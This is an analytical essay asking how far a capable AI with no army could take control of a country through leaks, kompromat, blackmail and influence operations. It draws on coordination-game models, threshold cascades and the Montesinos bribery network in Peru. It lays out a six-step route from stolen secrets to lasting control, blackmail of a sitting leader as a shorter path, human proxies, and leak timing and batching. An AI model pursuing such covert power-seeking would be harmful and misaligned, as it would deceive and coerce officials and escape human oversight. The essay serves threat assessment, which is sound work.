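# Taking control of a society through leaks and influence operations: how hard it is, and how much a capable AI could achieve

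## What it would mean to take control without force

People sometimes try to change who governs a country without using soldiers. They steal secrets, publish them, threaten to publish them, or spread stories under false names. In June 2025 Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister and still its dominant politician, released a recording of a phone call in which Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, called a Thai army commander an "opponent". Her main coalition partner left the government, 36 senators petitioned the Constitutional Court, and in August the court removed her from office, according to Sexton and Kapoor's *Thailand PM Paetongtarn Shinawatra sacked over Cambodia call* (2025).

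It is less clear what Hun Sen gained. In late June, he predicted that Thailand would have a new leader within three months and claimed to know who it would be, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did Hun Sen Call For Regime Change in Thailand?* (2025). He was right about the timing. *What Did Anutin, Hun Sen and the Thai Army Gain* (2025), an opinion piece in Khaosod English, cites an unnamed source in Cambodia who said Hun Sen had expected the new leader to be Prayut Chan-o-cha, a former general and a friend. The job went to Anutin Charnvirakul, who took a hard line against Cambodia, and by December the two countries were fighting their second war of the year.

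So the recording helped to bring down a prime minister but did not let Hun Sen choose the next one. The difference between removing a government and directing one matters a great deal for the newer question of whether a capable AI system with no army could gain power over a country by stealing, withholding and releasing information and by covert persuasion.

### Leaks, kompromat and influence operations

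A leak is the release of information that its holder meant to keep private. Selective disclosure means releasing some true information and holding back the rest to steer how people react. For instance, someone with the emails of two rival parties might publish only one party's. Selective disclosure is awkward to rebut because everything published is genuine.

In a hack-and-leak operation, someone breaks into a computer system, takes private material and publishes it for political effect. The best-known case is the release of Democratic National Committee emails by Russian intelligence agencies during the 2016 US election. In *Hack-and-Leak Operations*, Shires (2019) argued for treating these operations as a separate category, because cybersecurity specialists were studying only the break-ins and media scholars only the publicity. Outsiders often cannot tell a hack from a leak by an insider.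 *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), an analysis of four hack-and-leak operations against people with influence in US politics, points out that journalists or lawyers may obscure a hack for legal reasons, while victims may claim a hack to avoid scrutiny. This uncertainty complicates attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an operation and who ordered it.

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a target population or elite believes or does. It can use leaks, but it can also rely on invented stories or fake accounts. Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, reviewed the terms used by industry, governments and media and found no common terminology, so two organisations that report counts of "influence operations" may be counting different things.

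Kompromat is a Russian word for compromising material about a person, kept as a threat or released to do damage. In UCLA's *Who, us?* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Treisman called it a staple of Russian politics since at least the early 1990s and said the security services now generate most of it. It doesn't have to be entirely true. The Cipher Brief's *Blackmail Culture Goes Digital* describes a video in which Russia's security service, the FSB, combined real footage of an American diplomat walking and making a phone call with a fabricated scene of the diplomat soliciting a prostitute.

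Publishing a secret works differently from threatening to publish it. Publication uses the secret up, and audiences can grow numb to leaks. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) cites Alena Ledeneva's research on Russian election campaigns of the 1990s, which released so much damaging material that voters stopped reacting to all but the most scandalous. A threat can work on the same person for years, provided the secret stays secret. In Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, kept videos of politicians and others accepting bribes, and the regime fell after the videos leaked.

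Hübert and Little also built a mathematical model of a leader who holds kompromat on a subordinate. The threat of release can make the subordinate report honestly, which leaves both better off. But the material may leak by accident, or the leader may release it after wrongly suspecting a lie, and an organisation known for using kompromat damages the reputation of everyone who joins it. A hidden actor would also reveal its existence to anyone it threatened.

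### Four outcomes

Accounts of leaks and interference often run together four outcomes. In rising order of difficulty they are:

- Disruption, where a government loses people or the ability to act but the leader stays. In 1959 military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, who kept the presidency; Powell and Thyne (2011), who compile a standard dataset of coups, did not count the episode as one.
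- Removal of a leader, as with Paetongtarn.
- Installation of a chosen successor. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke identified 64 covert US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, and in 25 of them a US-backed government took power, according to a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book by Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*.
- Lasting control. In Venezuela heads of state wore down the checks on their own office until, by 2020, most observers regarded a once healthy democracy as authoritarian. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups at the research institute Forethought, gives this example in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

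Disruption and removal do not count as taking control, because other people decide what happens next. Installation counts only for as long as the successor does what the actor wants. Rovner and colleagues report O'Rourke's finding that governments the United States installed were no more likely than others to vote with it at the United Nations, share its foreign policy or increase trade with it. They were also no less likely to get into a militarised dispute with it over the following decade. Where the attempt failed, the surviving government became more hostile.

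Taking control in the full sense means taking lasting control, so we need a threshold for "lasting". Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days. That is sensible for deciding whether a coup succeeded, but far too short here. A fairer minimum would be that the control survives the first serious attempt to undo it, such as an election or a revolt by the person installed.

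### Why "without force" is a matter of degree

In a military coup, officers use the troops they command to replace the government abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, which some scholars call a self-coup, a sitting leader disables the courts, legislature and other bodies that limit the leader's power. In covert regime change, one state tries to replace another state's leadership while hiding its own role.

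Researchers define executive coups differently. Davidson describes them as mostly gradual. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts only rapid and illegal power grabs and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022. *Incumbent takeovers*, a broader dataset of power expansions by sitting leaders, lists 495 by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. The periods differ, but much of the difference in counts must come from the definitions.

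Nearly all of these involve force, at least in the background. A court can dismiss a prime minister because the police will act on its ruling and the army will let it stand. International IDEA's *Thailand* (2025) counts Paetongtarn as the fourth Shinawatra-affiliated politician to lose office early through either a military coup or a court ruling, part of a longer run of removals by conservative or military-aligned forces. The politicians concerned may have seen the judges and the generals as a single opponent.

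Much of a military coup is an influence operation aimed at the army. As Davidson summarises it for Filan, Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone in uniform that the coup has already succeeded. They take the radio station and announce that senior commanders support them, and the announcement becomes more credible when nobody contradicts it. A minority of the army can win this way, sometimes without bloodshed, even if most soldiers privately prefer the old government, because those soldiers do not know they are the majority.

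"Without force" is best taken to mean that the actor commands no armed people and has to get those who do command them to either act or stay out of it. This puts the actor at a disadvantage to Singh's plotters, who have at least a few battalions to make their broadcast believable. An actor with none would have to fake that show of force or get someone else to provide it.

### Six steps from a secret to a government

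Six steps separate getting hold of a secret from governing a country, and different people could stop the actor along the way.

1. Obtain material. The actor needs a way in: a hacked account, an insider, or a place in the conversation itself, which is what Hun Sen had. Security staff can stop this, and so can a target who is careful about what to write down or say on the phone.
2. Select what matters. The haul may be huge; in one of the four cases in *The Simulation of Scandal* it ran to tens of thousands of emails. The actor needs enough local political knowledge to see which few lines would turn which allies against the leader. Hardly anyone is placed to block this step, but the actor can easily misjudge it. Leaked US diplomatic cables fed Tunisian anger at elite corruption in late 2010 and contributed to the Arab Spring. Documentation of torture and murder in Syrian jails, far worse in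 content, met silence and stalemate.
3. Get it believed and reported. The actor needs outlets and a plausible account of where the material came from. The leakers in three of those four cases worked with leading newspapers and in the fourth with a tabloid. Editors can decline, and investigators can expose the break-in, at which point the scandal tends to become the hack and the accuser becomes the accused. An actor capable of superpersuasion, an ability to change minds well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, might need editors less.
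4. Force a removal. The actor needs a body with the power to dismiss the leader, and members of it who are willing: coalition partners, legislators, judges, generals. They can stop the process by doing nothing. In Paetongtarn's case the court split 6–3, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Suspended PM Paetongtarn Shinawatra from Office for Ethics Violation*, and it had already removed four other prime ministers in 17 years. Few countries have a court so used to the task.
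5. Install a successor. The actor needs a candidate, and O'Rourke treats a plausible domestic alternative as a precondition for states even to attempt regime change. An AI system would need a human proxy, a person who holds office or acts in public on behalf of a hidden actor, knowingly or not. Rival parties and voters can prefer somebody else.
6. Keep control. The actor needs a great many people to go on cooperating. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power in the face of widespread dissatisfaction. The proxy is a danger too, since the proxy now has a police force and the hidden actor still has none.

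Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the dependence on other people by replacing soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. That would change the last step completely, but only if governments and armies had already put such systems in place, and a leak can't make that happen by itself.

Blackmailing a sitting leader is one of the shorter routes, because it skips publication, removal and succession. The actor has to obtain the material, judge how much leverage it gives, and then keep the leader obedient. In theory, this takes the fewest resources of any way to gain real influence over a government. It is also the hardest to study, because the most successful cases never become public.

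### Base rates and steps

Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* defines a base rate as how common something is in a population or how often it has happened over some past period. In forecasting, the population is a set of comparable past cases. O'Rourke's figures give a simple base rate of 39%, or 25 successes in 64 attempts.

The success rate depends on which cases one chooses for comparison, a difficulty forecasters call the reference class problem. Within the same 64 attempts, the first eighteen "offensive" operations, those against governments that were already hostile, all failed, while about half of the operations against weaker or potential opponents succeeded. The rate also depends on which failures are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate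 is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, and undiscovered plots would lower it further.

None of these sets fits a hidden actor that uses only information. O'Rourke's covert operations include support for armed dissidents. Powell and Thyne define coups as "illegal and overt attempts" by the military or other elites inside the state, which excludes an outsider who works in secret and relies on a court to remove the leader. No AI system has ever taken over a government, but that count of zero gives very little information about the future. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns against relying on such a zero. Its example is an article that put Donald Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", found that none had ever won, and arrived at a 3% chance for 2016.

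That is the case for also breaking the forecast into steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method because it makes a forecaster think through each stage and helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. The objection is that enough stages can make anything look impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, argues that people avoid giving individual steps high probabilities, so the product ends up close to zero even when the outcome is likely. Six steps at 50% each give less than 2%, and six at 80% each give about 26%. Trump is again the cautionary example, because Nate Silver had described his route to the 2016 nomination, which he won, as "six stages of doom".

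A forecaster can guard against this by estimating each step's chance of success on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. An AI system that had picked the right document out of a million would probably also be good at judging which legislator to approach, so the estimates for later steps should be higher. The forecaster also has to estimate the chances of alternatives that a single chain of steps leaves out, such as blackmailing the incumbent, and add them in.

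## Theories of how information can replace force

To force a ruler out, an influence campaign has to use information where a coup uses soldiers. This is possible because rulers depend on other people's obedience. Police officers, clerks and soldiers carry out a president's orders partly because each of them expects the others to do the same. An officer who refuses alone risks prison, but if most of the force refuses, hardly anyone is left to make the arrests. The same officials can therefore keep a government in place or let it fall, depending on what they expect of one another, even if their private opinion of the president doesn't change.

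Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one outcome can last if people expect it. Anyone who can change those expectations has some power over who rules, even without an army.

### Coups and uprisings as coordination games

Singh concludes in *Seizing Power* that coup plotters succeed largely by seeming to have succeeded already. He calls this bluff "making a fact", and according to a review in Australian Outlook, it matters more than brute force or popularity. Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

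According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh's argument owes much to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a hacker privately sends each of 50 generals proof that the president plans to purge them. Each general now has a reason to defect but doesn't know whether the other 49 got the file or believed it. A television broadcast gives all 50 the same proof and also lets them know that the others have seen it. So someone who wants to remove a leader needs publicity even if they could convince everyone who matters in private.

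Singh also found a strong correlation between the plotters' rank and their success. When a chief of staff announces that the army has changed sides, the announcement helps make it true. A hidden outsider is at a disadvantage because it has no rank to back such an announcement.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), by the economist Chris Edmond, applies similar reasoning to popular uprisings. In its model, a regime falls only if enough citizens rise against it. Citizens have imperfect information about the regime's strength, and the regime can use propaganda to look stronger than it is.

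In the game without propaganda, a regime of strength θ falls if the share of citizens who rise up exceeds θ. A citizen who takes part loses p either way and gains 1 if the uprising succeeds. If everyone knew that θ was 0.5, the expectation of a mass uprising and the expectation of complete quiet would both be self-fulfilling. But if each citizen has a private, slightly inaccurate impression of θ and no firm opinion beforehand, the game has a single equilibrium, in which the regime falls if θ is below 1 − p.

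A citizen who is exactly undecided must put the chance of success at p, since the expected gain then equals the cost. The same errors in people's impressions that produce this estimate also mean that, when a regime is at its breaking point, a share 1 − p of citizens think it weaker than the undecided citizen does. They all rise up, so the breaking point is 1 − p. At a cost of 0.3, every regime weaker than 0.7 falls, while at a cost of 0.6, only those weaker than 0.4 do. A government can therefore survive by making protest seem more costly, without improving anyone's opinion of it.

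Edmond still finds a unique equilibrium when propaganda is added. If the number of information sources is fixed and each is precise enough, manipulation makes the regime harder to overthrow. Roughly, this is because citizens rely heavily on precise sources, so a small hidden bias changes many decisions at once. If the number of sources grows, and manipulating them takes more resources, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless it has strong economies of scale in controlling information. A leaker adds a source that the government does not control. How much this helps depends on how many other sources the government has already captured and how easily it could discredit the new one.

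Governments can also hurt themselves by responding. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a policymaker who can intervene early to make an attack less appealing. When people's private information is relatively imprecise, the signal sent by intervening helps a strong policymaker and harms a weak one. A weak government that answers a leak with emergency measures may therefore reveal more about its weakness to its officials than the leak did.

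### Why the effect of a leak is hard to predict

In Edmond's game, citizens differ only in what they have seen. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when people also differ in how many others must act before they do. He called this number or proportion a person's threshold. His main example is a riot, but the model covers any either-or decision, including an official's decision to desert a government.

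In a group of 100 officials, each might have a different threshold for defecting, meaning the number of others who must defect first. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the official with threshold 0 defects alone, which brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and so on until all 100 have defected. But if the official with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first defector, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two. That change raises the average threshold by only 0.01 but cuts the number of defectors from 100 to one.

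In general, let r(t) be the share that has defected by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first r for which F(r) = r.

Granovetter found that small changes in thresholds can also have large effects when the thresholds follow a bell curve rather than an even spread from 0 to 99. He kept the mean threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the number of people who act rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100. A leak that made some officials slightly braver and others slightly more cautious could push a government past that point, even if average opinion stayed the same.

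Chance also affects whether a crowd acts. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so only one person acts. Almost nothing happens in about half of the crowds, even though they are all drawn from the same population.

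Friendships can also affect whether an official acts. If friends count double, an official with a threshold of 50% may act after seeing only 48 of 100 colleagues defect. This can happen if 15 of the official's 20 friends are among the defectors, because the weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%. In simulations, however, friendships mostly hindered the large cascade. In most of the settings tested, the group that would otherwise have reached 100 actors most often ended with only one. The group that had stopped at one actor rarely got beyond five to ten.

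An opinion poll is therefore a poor guide for a leaker. Two ministries with equally disloyal staff could react to the same document in opposite ways, and the leaker might never learn why. The leaker would need to know who watches whom and the thresholds of particular people, above all the few who would move first.

A later study of Granovetter's model gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in the group, and so more predictable. Presumably it matters less that nobody is willing to join after just one other person if someone who usually waits for two occasionally joins early. But Macy and Evtushenko point out that even a group with a strong interest in acting together can still wait in frustration for someone to throw the first rock.

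The other reason is that an actor who can't predict which attempt will succeed can keep trying. Granovetter calculates that if each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, and a city with ten has only a 35% chance. The same calculation would apply to repeated leaks only if the attempts were independent, and political attempts usually aren't. A failed attempt reveals who was ready to act, and the ruler can dismiss those people before the next one.

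Thresholds are also hidden, often on purpose. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification: people who dislike a government conceal it while the opposition looks weak. In Kuran's model a person has a private preference x between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's) and must publicly back one side. Let S be the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to support the opposition. The person joins the opposition if

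F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F is the reward for standing with the opposition (unrelated to Granovetter's F), f is the reward for standing with the government, and N is the satisfaction of not lying about one's views. Each reward rises with the size of its camp. The formula omits the benefits of a better government because one person's choice hardly affects which government everybody gets.

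Exposing a leader's crimes may therefore do little to topple the leader, because officials may already believe the leader is a criminal. Evidence about S, meaning how many of their colleagues secretly agree, would sway them. On Kuran's account, leaked messages in which ministers ridicule the president could do more damage than proof of a stolen fortune.

Kuran gives evidence that revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In December 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini's own lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. In early 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989.

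Kuran explicitly restricts the theory to unanticipated revolutions, so these cases don't show how often observers expect a collapse that never comes. Cascades are also rare, and Lustick and Miodownik's *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model can explain both why they are possible and why they are rare. An actor with access to officials' private messages would know more about hidden preferences than the CIA did in 1977, but people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide whether to join a revolt.

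Studying successful agitators raises another selection problem. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that antigovernment feeling is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which revolution is possible and another in which it is certain not to happen. An active vanguard emerges only where people are already prepared to join in, so judging it by the uprisings that follow would overstate its effect. The same is presumably true of leakers, who have more reason to publish when a government already looks weak.

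### Ruling by managing information

Some rulers also use information to stay in power. Many twentieth-century dictators relied on fear, but Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that a newer type has largely displaced them: informational autocrats, who stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they are competent.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens cannot observe a leader's competence directly. They infer it from their living standards, state propaganda, and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow a leader they conclude is incompetent. The leader can pay for propaganda, censor the media, buy off the elite or equip the police. All of this costs money that could have raised living standards, so a leader who spends too much on looking competent leaves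 citizens poorer, which they take as evidence of incompetence.

According to Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent ruler can survive under these assumptions if economic shocks are not too large. The ruler's reputation may even improve while living standards fall. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, since a ruler does not need to censor elite members he has paid off. Propaganda works better when combined with either. The combination a country ends up with depends partly on the elite's failure to coordinate. A ruler who relies on censorship devotes a larger share of spending to censorship and propaganda in hard times.

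The theory describes rulers who use less visible force but still have plenty of it in reserve. The police are one of the ruler's four tools in the model, and real informational autocrats may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgencies and in civil wars. They also punish journalists, though they try to disguise the reason. The boundary between informational autocracy and low-quality democracy is unclear. Silvio Berlusconi's Italy and Cristina Kirchner's Argentina, for example, had features of both.

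In this theory, an outsider's leak can inform the public as an independent press would. It should hurt a ruler most when it concerns the ruler's competence and comes out during an economic slump. Evidence that a ruler is ruthless might do little damage, since a ruthless ruler can still be competent. But the methods for keeping power all require a treasury, a state broadcaster and a police force. A hidden actor could therefore use them only through a human proxy who already governed, and it would be the proxy who paid the elite.

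### Blackmail, bribes and threats

Controlling such a person would probably involve blackmail, but a blackmailer who punishes a refusal by publishing the secret loses all future leverage from it. A victim who sees this may refuse, expecting the blackmailer to keep the secret rather than give up that leverage. A known blackmailer with several victims can publish one victim's secret to show the others that the threat is real. This achieves little if there is only one victim or if the victims don't know about each other.

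The victim also has to believe that compliance buys silence. Let L be the victim's loss from exposure, q the chance of exposure after refusing, and r the chance of exposure after complying. The victim should accept a demand that costs c only if

c < (q − r) × L.

Suppose L is 100 and refusal leads to exposure 80% of the time. If compliance cuts the risk to 10%, the victim should accept any demand that would cause a loss of less than 70. If the blackmailer is careless or greedy and compliance only cuts the risk to 60%, the limit drops to 20. Making the threat more frightening doesn't help much if compliance doesn't reduce the risk of exposure.

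Digital files make r hard to lower because the blackmailer can always keep a copy. Handing over the material therefore proves nothing, and each act of compliance invites another demand. Reputation helps a blackmailer who has kept quiet for years. An anonymous actor starts without one and can't easily build one, because showing a new victim that it kept earlier secrets would mean revealing them. It could ask for small favours first and stay silent after each. Compliance may also give the blackmailer more leverage, since an official would want to hide having obeyed.

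A threat is more effective when combined with a bribe. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that influence officials with both bribes (*plata*, silver) and punishments (*plomo*, lead). Suppose the risk and guilt of doing a favour are as bad for an official as losing 10 units of money. A group that can only bribe must offer more than 10. If the group can also punish officials who refuse, and the punishment is as bad as losing 7, a bribe slightly above 3 is enough. The group may spend nothing on punishment, because it doesn't punish officials who take the bribe. Montesinos's videos combined bribes and threats, since each bribe he recorded also gave him material for a threat.

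In the model, threats also discourage able people from entering politics. Corruption is more frequent and politicians are less able when punishing officials is easier or when officials control more resources. Where the judiciary is weak, legal immunity for officials reduces corruption and may raise their quality, according to *¿Plata o Plomo?*, because an accusation of corruption is itself a form of *plomo*. Such immunity would weaken an information-only actor's threats of prosecution, but the actor could still threaten to expose officials to voters or spouses.

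*Plata y Plomo* (2026), which the American Economic Association summarises, supports the idea that groups switch between bribery and violence. It found that higher pay for officials in procurement-sensitive roles reduced malfeasance. Where organised crime was present, higher pay also led to more attacks on politicians, as criminal groups moved from bribery to violence. An actor without gunmen would have to fall back on exposure when bribery failed, which works only on people with something to hide.

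### When scandals come out and who believes them

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models how a sender times the release of information before a fixed deadline, such as an election. The sender wants to look good at the deadline and privately learns whether and when there is something to release. In the model, early release signals confidence because it exposes the material to more scrutiny, so bad senders release later than good ones.

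Suppose voters start out thinking that half of all accusations are true. If two months of scrutiny would expose 70% of the false ones, an accusation still standing after two months has about a 77% chance of being true. If three days would expose only 10%, the chance is about 53%. A liar does better with three days, and voters who understand this will discount a late accusation further. In the 2016 version, Gratton and colleagues show that the sender delays releasing the material and sometimes withholds it altogether.

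Gratton and colleagues found support for the model in the timing of US presidential scandals and US company flotations. *Vital Signs* (Holden, 2020) gives examples of fake scandals close to elections, including the October 1980 claim that President Carter's brother Billy was a Libyan agent of influence.

Selective disclosure fits this model awkwardly. Because the documents are real, the leaker benefits when people check their authenticity, but not when they look for what is missing. The leaker might therefore want reporters to have enough time to confirm the documents, but too little for anyone to find the rest. Releasing material in batches is one way to do this, since each new batch draws attention away from the gaps in the last.

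Who makes the accusation also matters. Dziuda and Howell treat a scandal as an accusation of misbehaviour, whether true or false. As the Becker Friedman Institute explains, their model has two parties and an elected official who belongs to one of them. The parties have information about the official's conduct, and weigh the value of continuing to work with the official against the damage to their own reputation.

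As the parties grow further apart, the opposition gains more from removing an official, whether or not the accusation is true, so it accuses on weaker evidence. The official's own party loses more from a departure, so it defends people it would once have dropped. Voters then learn little from either the accusation or the defence. Dziuda and Howell's *Political Scandal* concludes that polarisation makes scandals more likely and less informative. A scandal that only the opposition triggers damages both parties and sometimes improves the politician's reputation. A hacker who gives stolen emails to a leader's opponents may therefore help the leader.

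The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus, studying American scandals since Watergate, likewise concludes that polarisation helps politicians survive, according to Washington Monthly's *The Scandal About Scandals* (2025). But polarisation does not always bring more scandals. Those involving governors have dropped markedly since 2011, even as polarisation rose. The review attributes this to weaker oversight, because one party now controls the whole government in 38 states and has little reason to investigate itself. Polarisation may produce more accusations only where the opposing party has the power to investigate. A leak could replace the missing investigation, but it could not make the legislature willing to act.

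### Predictions that cases can test

The theories disagree about details, and some of their assumptions are plainly too neat. They do commit their authors to claims that historical cases could contradict:

- The seriousness of what a leak reveals should be a weak guide to whether the leader falls. Early, public defections by insiders should be a better one. If leaders regularly fell after grave revelations while their own camp stood firm, the coordination account would be in trouble.
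- Leaks from or through a leader's allies should do more harm than the same material from opponents, and the gap should widen with polarisation.
- Rulers who depend on a reputation for competence should be most vulnerable during economic trouble and where some independent media survive. A similar leak in good times, or under effective censorship, should fade.
- Blackmail should last longest when the blackmailer has a record of keeping quiet and keeps offering something in return. Mass publication of the files should end the control.
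- False accusations should cluster near deadlines. Leakers with authentic and complete material have less reason to wait.
- Starting a cascade should give the actor little say over the successor. In Granovetter's and Edmond's models people choose only whether to move against the government, and in Kuran's the opposition already has leaders and a programme. The job should go to whoever insiders already expect one another to accept.
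- New rulers who came to power through a cascade should turn on some of their own supporters. Kuran's explanation is that they remember how fast the last government's support vanished and fear that any opposition they tolerate could become unstoppable. A human proxy would have the same motive to turn on the hidden actor who arranged the victory.

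## Historical cases of control through secret files, bribes and propaganda

Peru in the 1990s is the best-documented case of governing through bribes and secret recordings. Vladimiro Montesinos had left the army in disgrace, accused of selling secret documents to the United States, then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He attached himself to Alberto Fujimori, a political novice who won the presidency in 1990 without a real party behind him, and Montesinos ran the national intelligence service, the SIN. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reports that within a year, retired generals were warning US intelligence officers that the service was in effect running the state.

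Montesinos demanded signed receipts for his bribes and filmed himself handing over the cash. McMillan and Zoido used the receipts, video transcripts, court and congressional evidence and their own interviews to draw up a price list of the bribes from 1998 to 2000, when his main goal was to win Fujimori a third term.

### What Montesinos bought

Fujimori's government used force before it paid the bribes. In April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed judges and prosecutors en masse, and the army sent tanks through the streets to show its support, as *The Permanent Coup* (2005) recounts. After a judicial "reform" in 1995, the government could fire any judge with provisional status, and by 1997 73% of the judiciary had that status. Judges who took Montesinos's money usually knew that the government could also end their careers.

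These are the prices that McMillan and Zoido found, in US dollars:

| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | 5,000–10,000 | about 250,000 for all judges | three of the five Supreme Court judges |
| Members of Congress | 5,000–20,000 | under 300,000 | ten, on top of his own side's 51 |
| Large television channels | 500,000–1.5 million | over 3 million | all of them |

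A television owner's bribe was typically about a hundred times as large as a politician's, and judges got slightly less than politicians. The channel with the most viewers received five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. Newspapers cost less, and one tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos had to give people reasons to stick to them. He paid in monthly instalments and didn't bargain as hard as he could have. When one congressman complained that he would spend five thousand in a week and asked for twenty thousand, Montesinos agreed. Congressmen who changed parties signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour. The contract with Channel 2 let Montesinos approve the headlines every day and veto any journalist. Each month the owners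 had to give him a letter of credit equal to the bribe, which he would destroy once they had done as he asked. McMillan and Zoido reprint the contract in full in an earlier version of their article.

The films were an awkward threat because they also showed Montesinos committing a crime. He could use them against his accomplices only if the whole network was already collapsing. They were more useful against Fujimori, who could not fire someone who could destroy his presidency. Montesinos also had footage from hidden cameras in a brothel, and reportedly used it to blackmail army officers and others.

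Montesinos needed a state's resources to do all this. By 2000 the SIN's secret budget gave him about $1.1 million a month to spend as he liked, and other ministries and the armed forces had been adding about $750,000 in cash. Television alone cost more than these two sources provided together, and he made up the difference from state contracts, arms deals and other illegal business.

### Why a television owner cost a hundred times as much

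The television channel owners' wealth explains part of the gap, since a few thousand dollars a month would hardly tempt them. But their channels were heavily in debt, which should have made them willing to accept smaller bribes.

McMillan and Zoido put more weight on bargaining power. In 2000 Fujimori's party needed ten more votes for a majority in Congress and had 69 opposition members to choose from, so Montesinos could pass over anyone who asked for too much. He bought twelve defectors, two more than he needed, so no single defector could demand more by threatening to end the majority. Another five stayed in their own parties as informants. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because one holdout could broadcast a scandal to the whole country. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what complete control was worth to Montesinos.

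Television could also create the common knowledge that a crowd needs before it will act. An honest judge who discovered a bribe had no way to tell the public if every channel belonged to Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido express this with a function V(M, J), the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J does the same for the judges:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0.

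Controlling the judges helps Montesinos only if he already controls the media. McMillan and Zoido infer that the news media, especially television, were the strongest check on the government.

I would take the prices as evidence of something narrower, which is what Montesinos was willing to pay.

Montesinos was so preoccupied with television that he had agents transcribing news broadcasts around the clock, and he may have overrated its importance. The figures for judges are also partly guesswork. More importantly, the list leaves out the army, because he rewarded officers with promotions instead of money. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. An outsider with no say over promotions might have to pay generals more than any broadcaster.

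The threat of coercion also influenced the owners who sold control of their coverage. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. After the channel reported on torture inside the SIN, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. These moves led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, which gave Montesinos good reason to prefer bribes. He had more violent methods for people with less public standing. According to Human Rights Watch, former members of the Colina Group, a death squad, testified that they worked from SIN offices for several months in 1991 and met Montesinos there.

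### How one tape brought the government down

On 14 September 2000, two opposition congressmen showed reporters a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken the video from his office. A television channel had earlier fired one of the two congressmen, Luis Iberico, in return for $50,000 from Montesinos.

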